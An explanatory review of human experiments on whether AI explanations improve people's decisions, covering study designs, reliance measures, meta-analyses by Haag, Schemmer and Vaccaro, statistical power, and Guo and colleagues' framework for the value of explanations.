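# Why human studies of AI transparency disagree, and what safety requirements should do about it

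## What do studies of AI explanations test?

An explanation is information shown with an AI output that is meant to tell a person why the system produced it. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to provide such explanations. It grew up around machine learning, in which a program adjusts many internal numbers, sometimes millions, until its outputs fit past data. A person who reads those numbers learns very little about why the system turned down a particular loan or flagged a particular scan. Transparency is broader than explanation and includes any disclosure of how a system works, how reliable it is, or why it gave an output. For example, a bank that publishes the error rate of its credit model is being transparent, even if it doesn't explain individual decisions.

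When AI systems advise on loans, diagnoses or computer code, a person often makes the final decision and may be the only safeguard against a wrong output. Laws and safety policies that call for explainable systems rest partly on the idea that explanations help that person catch errors. Testing this idea requires experiments on people, but in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) cite an estimate that only about a fifth of evaluations of explanation methods involve human subjects, though their own search of five years of leading conferences found 97 papers with user studies.

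### The main kinds of explanation

A feature attribution lists the parts of the input that pushed the output up or down. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a model that predicts flu. The doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. Their method, LIME, gets these weights without looking inside the model. It makes many copies of the case with some features removed, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. Formally, it picks the simple model *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*), where *L* measures how badly *g* approximates the real model *f* near the case, *π* defines what counts as near, and *Ω* penalises complexity. The weights therefore apply only to cases similar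 to this patient's. For images, the attribution is usually a heatmap of the regions that mattered.

Example-based explanations show other cases alongside the current one. According to *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025), the cases shown in medicine are usually past patients with similar lab tests or clinical signs, or patients who received a different diagnosis.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Ideally, the change is as small as possible, with everything else held constant. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. These explanations were meant for the applicant, who may want to understand the refusal,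 contest it or do better next time. The experiments described below instead mostly test people who make decisions with the AI's help.

Written rationales explain AI advice in ordinary prose, which is easy to read and can be persuasive even when the advice is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), a language model judged whether a used car's asking price was reasonable and wrote a short justification from the photographs, the technical specifications or both. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), an experiment with clinicians, written explanations led to severe over-reliance (accepting wrong AI advice), although they could help when combined with heatmaps.

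Finally, a reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes before its answer, such as four lines of working on an arithmetic problem. It may not reflect how the model reached the answer. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) test whether people can use traces, without treating them as faithful records. They took correct traces, planted exactly one error in some of them (such as a wrong sum or a premise that contradicts the problem) and had participants look for errors.

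### How an experiment runs

Suppose researchers want to know whether explanations help people judge loan applications. They start with old loans whose outcomes the bank knows, so the correct answer is to approve if the borrower repaid and refuse if not. They run an AI system on these loans and choose a set on which it is right, say, seven times in ten. The set has to include wrong advice so that the researchers can see whether people catch the AI's errors.

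Next they recruit participants, and a computer randomly assigns each one to a group. All the groups judge the same sort of applications, and only the help on the screen differs. Each participant works through the cases and may also fill in a questionnaire, and the researchers score the decisions against the known answers. Because random assignment spreads skill, patience and prior opinions about AI roughly evenly across the groups, the researchers can attribute a difference larger than chance would explain to the help.

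Many experiments ask people to decide each case twice, before and after seeing the AI's advice, to test whether the advice changes their minds. The method comes from older research on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then decides how to use the advice (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025). In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Twenty of the 22 also used lay people or crowd workers (people paid to do short tasks online), and seven simulated the AI instead of building one. The average sample was about 309 people.

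Participants rarely get much time to learn. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) examined the designs of 74 studies of people working with AI. They found that the typical study has a single session without practice, with a median of 30 cases, and that participants usually aren't told the correct answer after each case.

The number of wrong recommendations in a study matters as well as the number of participants. *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals* (2024) reports that participants tended to accept more wrong recommendations when an explanation came with them. But each group saw only one wrong recommendation, so this is very limited evidence.

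### No help, AI-only support and explained advice

An experiment can compare up to three conditions. People decide alone (no help), see the AI's advice without an explanation (AI-only support), or see the same advice with an explanation (explained advice).

A study's comparison group determines what it tests. Comparing people who get AI advice with explanations to people who get no help shows whether the advice and explanations together are useful, which a bank would reasonably want to know before buying such a system. It can't show whether the explanations contributed anything, because the advice alone might account for the whole benefit. Testing that requires a comparison with people who get the same AI advice without explanations.

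Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared no help, AI advice alone and AI advice with an explanation. They gave difficult visual puzzles to 100 people in five groups, using an AI that was right on six puzzles out of ten. People without help solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The four groups with AI advice solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and did not differ significantly from one another, whether the advice came alone or with a written rationale, a heatmap or a set of probabilities. Without the AI-only group, the researchers could have accurately reported that explained advice more than doubled people's scores, but that result would not have shown whether the explanations helped. With 20 people per group, the study could still have missed a modest benefit from explanations. The pattern is not limited to puzzles. Haag (2026), in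 *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies and found that explained AI support produced a moderate gain over no help but only a small one over AI-only support.

### Scoring the decisions

Here are ten invented loan cases, judged by one participant with AI advice.

| Case | Correct answer | AI advice | Participant's decision | What happened |
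|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve | Approve | Approve | Accepted right advice |
| 2 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Accepted right advice |
| 3 | Approve | Approve | Approve | Accepted right advice |
| 4 | Refuse | Refuse | Approve | Rejected right advice |
| 5 | Approve | Approve | Approve | Accepted right advice |
| 6 | Refuse | Approve | Approve | Accepted wrong advice |
| 7 | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Rejected right advice |
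| 8 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Accepted right advice |
| 9 | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Rejected wrong advice |
| 10 | Refuse | Approve | Approve | Accepted wrong advice |

Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct, here six in ten. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, as the participant did in cases 6 and 10. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, as in cases 4 and 7. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, as the participant did in the other six cases.

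A participant can score well on accuracy without catching any of the AI's errors. A second participant who accepted all ten recommendations would score seven, one better than the first, but would miss all three of the AI's errors. This person would look like a better decision-maker than the first but would be useless as a safety check.

Trust is not in the table because it is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. It does not always match behaviour, since, as Raees and Papangelis point out, people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

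Mishra and colleagues measured these distinctions in an experiment on used-car prices. They recruited 240 people who had bought or evaluated a used car before, showed each person 16 listings, and asked whether each price was reasonable or too high. Three independent automotive experts had determined the correct answers, and the AI was right in exactly 75% of cases. All participants saw the AI's overall verdict, and half also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. Half of the participants in each condition also received written explanations, making four groups of 60. The figures are percentages of all decisions in each group.

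| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 50.8 | 24.2 | 14.1 | 10.9 | 61.8 |
| Overall verdict, explained | 53.9 | 21.1 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 63.9 |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 54.1 | 20.9 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 63.1 |
| Overall and separate verdicts, explained | 58.0 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 66.9 |

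Explanations raised accuracy by getting people to agree with the AI more often. When the AI was right, people accepted its advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. When it was wrong, they rejected its advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. Explanations therefore improved decisions about cars on average, but people accepted the AI's wrong advice roughly six times in ten with or without them. That is the important figure for anyone relying on a person to catch the AI's errors. All four groups also scored below the 75% they would have reached by accepting all of the AI's advice.

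### Three ways for studies to disagree

People who say the evidence on explanations conflicts may mean different things. The plainest conflict is when studies find opposite effects on the same outcome, such as task performance. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that people inspecting products for defects did better with explanations than with unexplained AI advice, and took no longer. Haag, however, describes an experiment by Bauer and colleagues (2023) in which explanations distorted how people weighed the available information and lowered their performance. This kind of conflict needs explaining, perhaps by differences in the task or the participants.

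Other conflicts arise because researchers measured different outcomes. In another of their experiments, Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve puzzles in stages. Accuracy was 37.0% before any help, 49.8% once the AI's answer appeared and 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed when the answer appeared (3.66, then 3.61) and rose to 3.81 with the explanation. These results could support both a report that explanations make people more confident and a report that they don't improve performance. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, found a similar split when they gave 800 people an AI's moral judgement together with its reasoning, which often contained a planted flaw. Confident wording made people less likely to report an error but left their trust in the system about the same, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed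 the harm.

In the third sort of disagreement, one study finds a statistically significant effect, meaning one so large that chance alone would seldom produce it, and another does not, but the two results may not conflict. In the used-car experiment, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points among people who saw the separate verdicts, which was significant on its own. Among people who saw only the overall verdict, the gain was 2.1 points. This was far too small for groups of 60, since Mishra and colleagues calculate that a difference between two such groups had to be about 5.9 points to be detected reliably. If two teams had each run half of this experiment, one might have reported that explanations help and the other that they make no difference. The proper test is whether the two gains differ by more than chance would allow, and they did not (*p* = .304).

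## What do the pooled results show?

A single small study can seldom settle whether explanations help, so several researchers have pooled many studies in meta-analyses, which average the results and give more weight to the more precise ones. These analyses suggest that when people receive advice with an explanation, most of the gain in accuracy comes from the advice, and the explanation adds very little on average.

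### How a meta-analysis combines results

Experiments use different scores, so a meta-analyst first converts each result into an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) was the first attempt to pool experiments on explained advice. In one of the experiments it covers, Buçinca and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge from photographs whether a meal's fat content was above a threshold. People given explained advice got 74% right, and people given advice without explanations got 68%. The spread was about 12 percentage points, so the effect size is about 6/12, or 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one.

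A meta-analysis then averages the effect sizes. The usual model allows the true effect to differ between studies, since an explanation might help people judge meals but not loans. Each result is weighted by 1/(*v* + *τ*²), where *v* is the result's variance due to chance, which is smaller in larger studies, and *τ*² is the variance of the true effects across studies.

Heterogeneity is variation between results beyond what chance would produce. Researchers often report it as a percentage, *I*² = (*Q* − *df*)/*Q*. *Q* is the sum of the squared distances of the results from their average, with each distance scaled by that result's sampling error. If the results differed only by chance, *Q* would be close to *df*, the number of results minus one. When Haag compared explained advice with AI-only support, *Q* was 133.48 for 68 results. *I*² was therefore (133.48 − 67)/133.48, or 50%, so about half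 of the variation was beyond what chance would produce.

### Which experiments Haag included

Haag's meta-analysis is the larger of the two on explanations, and its average covers only the kinds of studies that met its entry rules. Haag searched three databases and then followed citations in both directions. An article had to describe an experiment on people, use feature attributions, counterfactuals or examples as explanations, and measure how well people did the task. It also needed a control group with either no help or AI support without explanations, different participants in each condition, decisions that were either right or wrong, and enough data to calculate the spread. Haag left out experiments that showed the explanation only after the decision and those that asked people to guess what the model would predict. This left 27 articles, with 33 studies and 131 groups of participants.

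Haag excluded 101 of the assessed articles because they did not measure task performance, and another 82 because they had no suitable control group. Those 82 alone are three times the number of articles included. Much of the research on explanations therefore can't show whether explanations improve task performance, as laws and safety policies assume they do.

The rules also limit what the average covers. People who decide first without an explanation and then with one may improve through practice. Haag avoided this problem by requiring different participants in each condition, but that rule also excludes many experiments that show people the advice in stages. Haag's pool has no studies in which people estimate a quantity such as a price, none that test whether explanations teach people to do better later, and none on the reasoning traces of language models. The participants mostly did short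 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a mushroom was edible, a hotel review was fake or a strawberry was rotten.

### How much the explanation adds

Haag found that advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 compared with no help (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76, the range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well). The analysis covered about 4,589 participants. Its *I*² was 86%, so the benefit varied a great deal between settings.

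The comparison with AI-only support covered 7,706 participants and gave an effect of 0.09, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.16. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 raises accuracy by about five points and an effect of 0.09 raises it by slightly less than one. At 0.09, the explanation would add about one correct decision in every 110.

Schemmer and colleagues had found almost the same thing with far less data, since they could use only nine of the 393 articles they began with. Explained advice had an effect of 0.59 compared with no help, but only 0.07 compared with AI-only support. The interval for the second effect ran from −0.15 to 0.30, so it could be a modest benefit or a modest harm. That comparison used only 11 results, some with as few as nine people per condition. Two of the 11 tested confidence scores, which Schemmer and colleagues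 counted as explanations. Haag sometimes counted advice with a confidence score as AI-only support instead, so the two averages measure slightly different comparisons, although they are close.

Schemmer and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect would fall in a new setting. It ran from −0.59 to 0.74. A bank planning to add explanations to its loan system could not have used those nine articles to rule out either a moderate loss or a fairly large gain.

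### How firm is the small benefit?

Haag repeated the main analysis on different subsets of the results. All the effects in this table compare explained advice with AI-only support.

| Results included | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 68 results | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Without five influential results | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
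| Only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Only studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

In one check, Haag looked for results that lay unusually far from the average, given their precision, and found five. Removing them barely changed the average but lowered *I*² from 50% to 15%, a level that chance could easily produce. Haag concludes that a few unusual conditions account for most of the disagreement, and that the studies do not conflict in general.

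That is plausible, but the check is weak evidence on its own. Removing the most extreme results makes any collection of studies look more consistent, and about three of 68 results would fall that far out by chance. The five results may also come from the settings where explanations help or harm most. If so, a regulator would want to study them closely.

The other check was whether weaker studies reported larger benefits. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted its result. Common problems included unclear random assignment, dropping participants after assignment and not publishing an analysis plan. Seventeen studies were at low risk, 12 raised some concerns and four were at high risk. The benefit of explanations grew with the risk of bias, from 0.05 in the low-risk studies to 0.28 in the high-risk ones, and the differences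 were statistically significant (*p* = 0.02).

Removing the four high-risk studies seriously weakens the claim that explanations improve accuracy, because the average falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. Haag's ratings were also fairly lenient, since a study whose only fault was a missing analysis plan still counted as low risk. However, the estimate of 0.28 for the high-risk studies comes from only four studies, and the interval for the low-risk studies still allows a benefit of up to 0.14.

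The type of explanation made no significant difference (*p* = 0.49). Only feature attributions had a significant effect, but the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to include the same benefit. This table is therefore weak evidence for choosing attributions over the other two types.

Haag's analysis is the best available answer to a narrow question, because it rests on comparisons between groups that differed only in whether they saw an explanation. But the 68 results come from no more than 33 studies, and results from the same study tend to resemble each other. Haag divided up shared control groups but otherwise treated the results as independent, which can make an interval too narrow. The lower limit is 0.01, so even a slightly wider interval would include zero.

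### When the person or the AI is better alone

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) asked more broadly whether a person with AI does better than either would alone. They pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.39). There were losses on average in tasks where people chose between options. Results pointed towards gains in the smaller group of tasks where people created something, such as text or images.

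The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and together they reached 69%. When the task was to classify images of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If they are right, human review works least well on tasks where the AI outperforms people, and AI systems have improved a great deal since mid-2023.

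Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant difference in how well the combination did between experiments that provided explanations and those that didn't. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, even though the pool is larger. Haag compared groups within the same experiment, while Vaccaro and colleagues compared separate experiments, which may also have differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems.

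Their analysis is otherwise the more careful of the two. They registered their plan in advance and used a model that accounts for several results coming from one experiment, which a referee praised in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. They also found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people, so the gain of 0.64 over people alone may be too high. *I*² was above 90% for both main results, and Vaccaro and colleagues say much of the variation in effect sizes remains unexplained.

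### Counting studies on trust

Results on trust are also split. Of the 97 papers that Rong and colleagues reviewed, 31 measured trust, either by questionnaire or through behaviour such as how often people agreed with the AI. About half of these found that explanations increased trust. Explanations tended to make people feel that they understood the system, but tests of that understanding gave mixed results.

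A count like this shows what researchers have reported, but it is a poor guide to whether they disagree, because it ignores the size of each effect and the number of participants. Suppose explanations always raised trust by 0.39 standard deviations, and every study had 50 people per group. Each study would have about an even chance of a significant result. About half the papers would report that explanations raise trust and the rest would report no effect, even though the true effect was the same in all of them.

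### How small studies produce disagreement

The problem is much worse for effects as small as 0.09. A study's power is its chance of getting a significant result when an effect of a given size exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*²

where *d* is the effect size, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% target. For an effect of 0.09, this gives 15.7/0.0081, or about 1,940 people per group. For an effect of 0.05, which Haag found in the low-risk studies, it gives about 6,300.

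Experiments on explanations are much smaller than this. An experiment that split the average sample in Raees and Papangelis's review, about 309 people, into two groups would detect an effect of 0.09 about 12% of the time. A study with 20 people per group, like the visual-puzzle experiment described earlier, would detect it about 6% of the time. That is barely above the 5% of studies that would report a significant effect if explanations did nothing.

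Suppose that explanations improve performance by 0.09 in every setting, and 100 research teams each compare AI advice with and without explanations. The table shows roughly what they would report.

| People per group | Significant benefit | Significant harm | No significant effect | Explained group scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 94 | 39 |
| 100 | 9 | fewer than 1 | 90 | 26 |
| 500 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 8 |
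| 1,940 | 80 | 0 | 20 | fewer than 1 |

With 20 people per group, 39 of the 100 teams would see the explained group do worse, and one of them would probably publish a finding that explanations cause harm. Five teams would find a significant benefit, but a result has to reach about 0.62 to be significant in a study this small, so each would overstate the true effect about sevenfold. Anyone who read all 100 papers would think the evidence conflicted, although every team had studied the same effect.

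The real studies are somewhat like this imaginary case. Haag's analysis had 7,706 participants, or about 113 for each of its 68 results. A study of that size would detect an effect of 0.09 only about 8% of the time, so most of these studies would have found nothing significant even if explanations reliably gave a small benefit. However, *I*² was 50% in Haag's analysis, whereas it would be close to zero in the imaginary case, so some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences between settings rather than chance.

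Researchers can learn more from a small sample if each participant makes decisions both with and without explanations, because differences in skill between people then largely cancel out. They would have to vary the order so that improvement from practice is not mistaken for a benefit of explanations.

### What an average near zero can hide

A small average can come from large effects in opposite directions. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) tested the same kind of explanation on two tasks. Each explanation was a rule stating which facts were enough to determine the AI's prediction. They concluded that AI predictions tended to help people and that explanations added no particular benefit.

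The two tasks gave opposite results. Schemmer and colleagues report that people who predicted strangers' incomes were right 73% of the time with explanations and 70% without, an effect of 0.28. People who predicted whether defendants would reoffend were right 60% of the time with explanations and 63.9% without, an effect of −0.55. These numbers are approximate because Schemmer and colleagues had to read the spread of scores off published charts for many studies, but the average of the two effects is slightly negative and describes neither task well.

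Opposite effects can also cancel out within one task. When there are only two possible answers, the change in accuracy that an explanation produces is

*change in accuracy* = *p* × *R* − (1 − *p*) × *W*

where *p* is the share of cases on which the AI is right, *R* is the rise in how often people accept its right advice, and *W* is the rise in how often they accept its wrong advice. Suppose an AI is right half the time, and explanations make people 10 percentage points more likely to accept whatever it recommends. Accuracy does not change, because the gain on right advice equals the loss on wrong advice. But people now miss more of the AI's errors.

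If the AI is right 90% of the time, the same change in behaviour raises accuracy by 8 points. A meta-analysis of accuracy would record a benefit, even though people have become worse at catching errors. Conversely, an explanation that led people to reject more wrong advice, and slightly more right advice as well, might leave accuracy unchanged and still be worth having if the AI's errors were dangerous.

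The pooled studies show signs of such shifts. Schemmer and colleagues report that in several experiments explanations made people more likely to accept AI advice in general. Only one of the nine articles they reviewed, the study of meals, found that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, because examples helped them notice the AI's mistakes. In another, Carton and colleagues (2020) had people look for toxic online comments with the suspect words highlighted. The highlighting had no clear effect on overall accuracy, but people tended to miss more toxic comments and raise fewer false alarms. For a website whose priority is removing abuse, that is a worse result, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

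Conditions of use can matter too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues and found that results with explanations pointed in opposite directions depending on whether participants found out the correct answers as they went along.

Accuracy also counts every error equally, however serious. A referee of Vaccaro and colleagues' paper objected that people supervise AI in high-stakes work mainly to guard against rare failures, which a comparison of average performance does not capture. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed, and wrote that a person may be worth including even when the AI is more accurate on average, if that person prevents some of the rare but very serious errors. Most experiments are poorly suited to testing this. In a typical session of 30 cases with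 an AI that is right three times in four, a participant sees seven or eight wrong recommendations and so has good reason to look for errors. Someone who checks a system that fails once in a thousand cases may go weeks without seeing an error, and the pooled results provide very little evidence on whether an explanation would help that person notice one.

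## Why does the choice of task change the result?

An explanation can only improve a decision if it helps people with something they would otherwise get wrong, and whether it does depends on the task. Cohen and colleagues found that explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy on the visual puzzles described earlier. But in their experiment on logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, people who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, while people who also saw a language model's written explanation got 72.5%.

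### Visual puzzles and logic questions

The logic experiment had 80 students in four groups of 20. Each student answered ten four-option questions, and the AI was right on six. In the table, a student corrects an error by choosing the right answer when the AI's answer is wrong. All figures in the table are percentages.

| What students saw | Right advice accepted | AI errors corrected | Correct answers |
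|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

About 16 of the 24 points gained came from students accepting correct advice more often, and the other eight came from correcting the AI's errors. Even with the best explanations, students corrected fewer than half of the errors.

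Chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large, even with only twenty people per group. On the puzzles, the group with written explanations scored about 57%, within 3.5 points of every other group with AI advice. The gains on the two tasks therefore differ by at least 20 points. With groups this small, the standard error of that difference is roughly seven points, so the gap is nearly three times what chance would typically produce.

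Cohen and colleagues probably misreport one of their supporting statistics. They give *H*(3) = 22.30 for both accuracy and corrected errors, and two different outcomes would hardly ever match to two decimal places. A rough calculation from the percentages in the table, treating every answer as independent, gives an *H* of about 7 for corrected errors, and chance alone would produce a value that high about 7% of the time. The evidence that explanations helped students correct errors is therefore weaker than the evidence that they raised accuracy.

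A bigger problem is that the two experiments differed in much more than the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations for the puzzles, and ChatGPT-5, a newer model, wrote those for the logic questions. Even within the puzzle experiment, the heatmaps and probabilities came from a third system, a neural network called DCNet, and the group without explanations saw a mixture of answers from Claude and DCNet. Cohen and colleagues also chose each group's puzzles separately so that its AI would be right on six out of ten, which means some groups may have had harder puzzles.

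Cohen and colleagues also gave the models different instructions. For the puzzles, they asked Claude to explain the answer it thought best. For the logic questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on all four options and say how each related to the argument. A student who doubts the AI's answer can use comments on the other options to find a better one, but gets much less help from an explanation of the AI's answer alone.

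An older and larger experiment suggests that the explanations mattered at least as much as the task. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave LSAT questions to about 100 people per group, along with help from an AI that was right 65% of the time. People who saw an expert's explanations did no better than people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The explanations were adapted from an exam preparation book and were at most two sentences long. Cohen and colleagues reused them for their expert group, which scored 17 points below the group that read ChatGPT-5's explanations. If logic questions simply suited written explanations, the expert's should have helped more than they did.

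Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit logic questions better than visual puzzles, because readers of a puzzle explanation have to translate the words back into shapes and positions. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the effect of the task from the effects of the model or the quality of the explanations. The safest conclusion is that ChatGPT-5's explanations helped these students answer these ten questions.

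### How much could an explanation add?

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes a way to estimate how much explanations could help with a given task. The first step is to specify the decision: the possible actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a score for each action in each state. In the paper's medical example, a doctor decides whether to take a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while leaving the patient alone scores 0.5 either way.

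They then imagine an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the available information relates to the truth and always takes the action with the highest expected score. With information *V*, this reasoner's average score is

*R*(*V*) = E<sub>*v*</sub>[max<sub>*a*</sub> E(*u*(*a*, *s*) | *v*)]

where *u*(*a*, *s*) is the score for action *a* in state *s*. For each piece of information *v* that might turn up, the reasoner picks the best action, and *R* averages the resulting scores. Nobody with the same information can do better on average, so *R*(*V*) is a ceiling on human performance.

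The theoretic value of an explanation is *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅), the reasoner's score given everything the person can see about the case (*X*) minus its score given only how common each state is (∅). In the medical example, which uses real hospital records, the reasoner scores about 0.5 without the patient's information and gains about 0.12 from seeing it. The theoretic value depends only on the decision, so it is the same for every explanation method. If the details of a case are weak evidence about the right answer, no method of explaining them can help much.

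The human-complementary value measures the useful information that people are not yet using. It is *R*(*X*) − *R*(*A*), where *A* is the decisions people make without the explanation. Guo and colleagues calculate *R*(*A*) by letting the ideal reasoner make the best use of those decisions alone. In the medical example, the human-complementary value is again about 0.12, so the doctors' decisions, which Guo and colleagues simulated from radiology reports, captured almost none of the available value.

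The behavioural value is people's actual average score with the explanation minus their average score without it. The experiments that compare explained advice with AI-only support measure this value, and the other two values help to interpret it. A behavioural value near zero suggests a poor explanation if people were missing a lot of useful information, but it is to be expected if they were missing very little.

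These ceilings are hard to estimate for text and images. Almost every review or scan is unique, so a reasoner that memorised the data would appear perfect. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues group similar cases and check that the reasoner does about as well on cases it has not seen. Their estimates therefore depend partly on how they form the groups.

### Why explanations can't help an ideal reasoner

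Most methods calculate an explanation from the case and the AI's prediction. Guo and colleagues prove that such an explanation is useless to an ideal reasoner who already has both:

*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*)

Here *Ŷ* is the prediction and *Z* the explanation. For a given case and prediction, the method always produces the same explanation, whether the prediction is right or wrong, so seeing the explanation can't change the odds that the prediction is right. By the same reasoning, an ideal reasoner who can see everything the AI sees gains nothing from the prediction either.

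Real people often do better with AI advice, so they are not ideal reasoners. The proof shows that this kind of explanation can help only by making up for a human limitation. A person may skim a long review and miss the one telling phrase, which a highlight would help them notice. Or they may understand the case but struggle to decide whether to trust the AI, and an explanation lets them compare its reasons with what they know.

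Both kinds of help require some knowledge of the task. Someone who doesn't know how fake reviews differ from genuine ones can't tell whether the highlighted words are good evidence. Guo and colleagues point out that such a person would need direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the AI is right. The same heatmap could therefore help on a task where people overlook evidence they would recognise, but not on one where they already see the evidence or can't interpret it.

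The proof doesn't cover explanations that bring in new information. If an AI answers a factual question and shows a passage from an encyclopedia, even an ideal reasoner who hadn't read the passage could learn something from it.

### Fake hotel reviews and product reviews

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to two older experiments with very different results. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowd workers to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fake ones that other crowd workers had written. Each group had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews. People without help were right 51.1% of the time, about chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 69.7% for those who saw the answer and two similar reviews as examples,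 and 72.5% for those who saw the answer and a heatmap of the important words.

In the other experiment, part of the study by Bansal and colleagues, about 100 people per group judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. The researchers chose reviews on which the AI was right 84% of the time, so that it would be about as accurate as people. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when highlighted words supported the AI's answer.

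The table gives the behavioural values that Guo and colleagues calculated, in percentage points of accuracy. The comparison group saw the AI's answer without an explanation. For the beer and book reviews, they also saw the AI's confidence.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Heatmap | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Hotel reviews | Similar reviews | 8 | 4 to 11 |
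| Hotel reviews | Random highlighting | 7 | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews | Words for the AI's answer | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Book reviews | Words for both answers | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Beer reviews | Words for the AI's answer | −1 | −2 to 0 |
| Beer reviews | Words for both answers | −2 | −3 to −1 |

Highlights that an expert had chosen made no difference on either product.

Guo and colleagues attribute the contrast to how well people did without explanations. On the hotel reviews, people's decisions captured only about a fifth of the value that an ideal reasoner could get from the text, which left a lot of room for improvement. In the experiment on judging a review's tone, people already did well, and nearly all the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people were already using. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted that these explanations would not help.

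The random highlighting casts doubt on part of this account. Lai and Tan included it as a kind of placebo, with the computer picking words at random, so the highlights gave no information about the review. The random highlights still raised accuracy by seven points, compared with ten for the real heatmap. Highlighting of any kind probably made people more willing to follow the AI, which is enough to raise accuracy when the AI is right 87% of the time.

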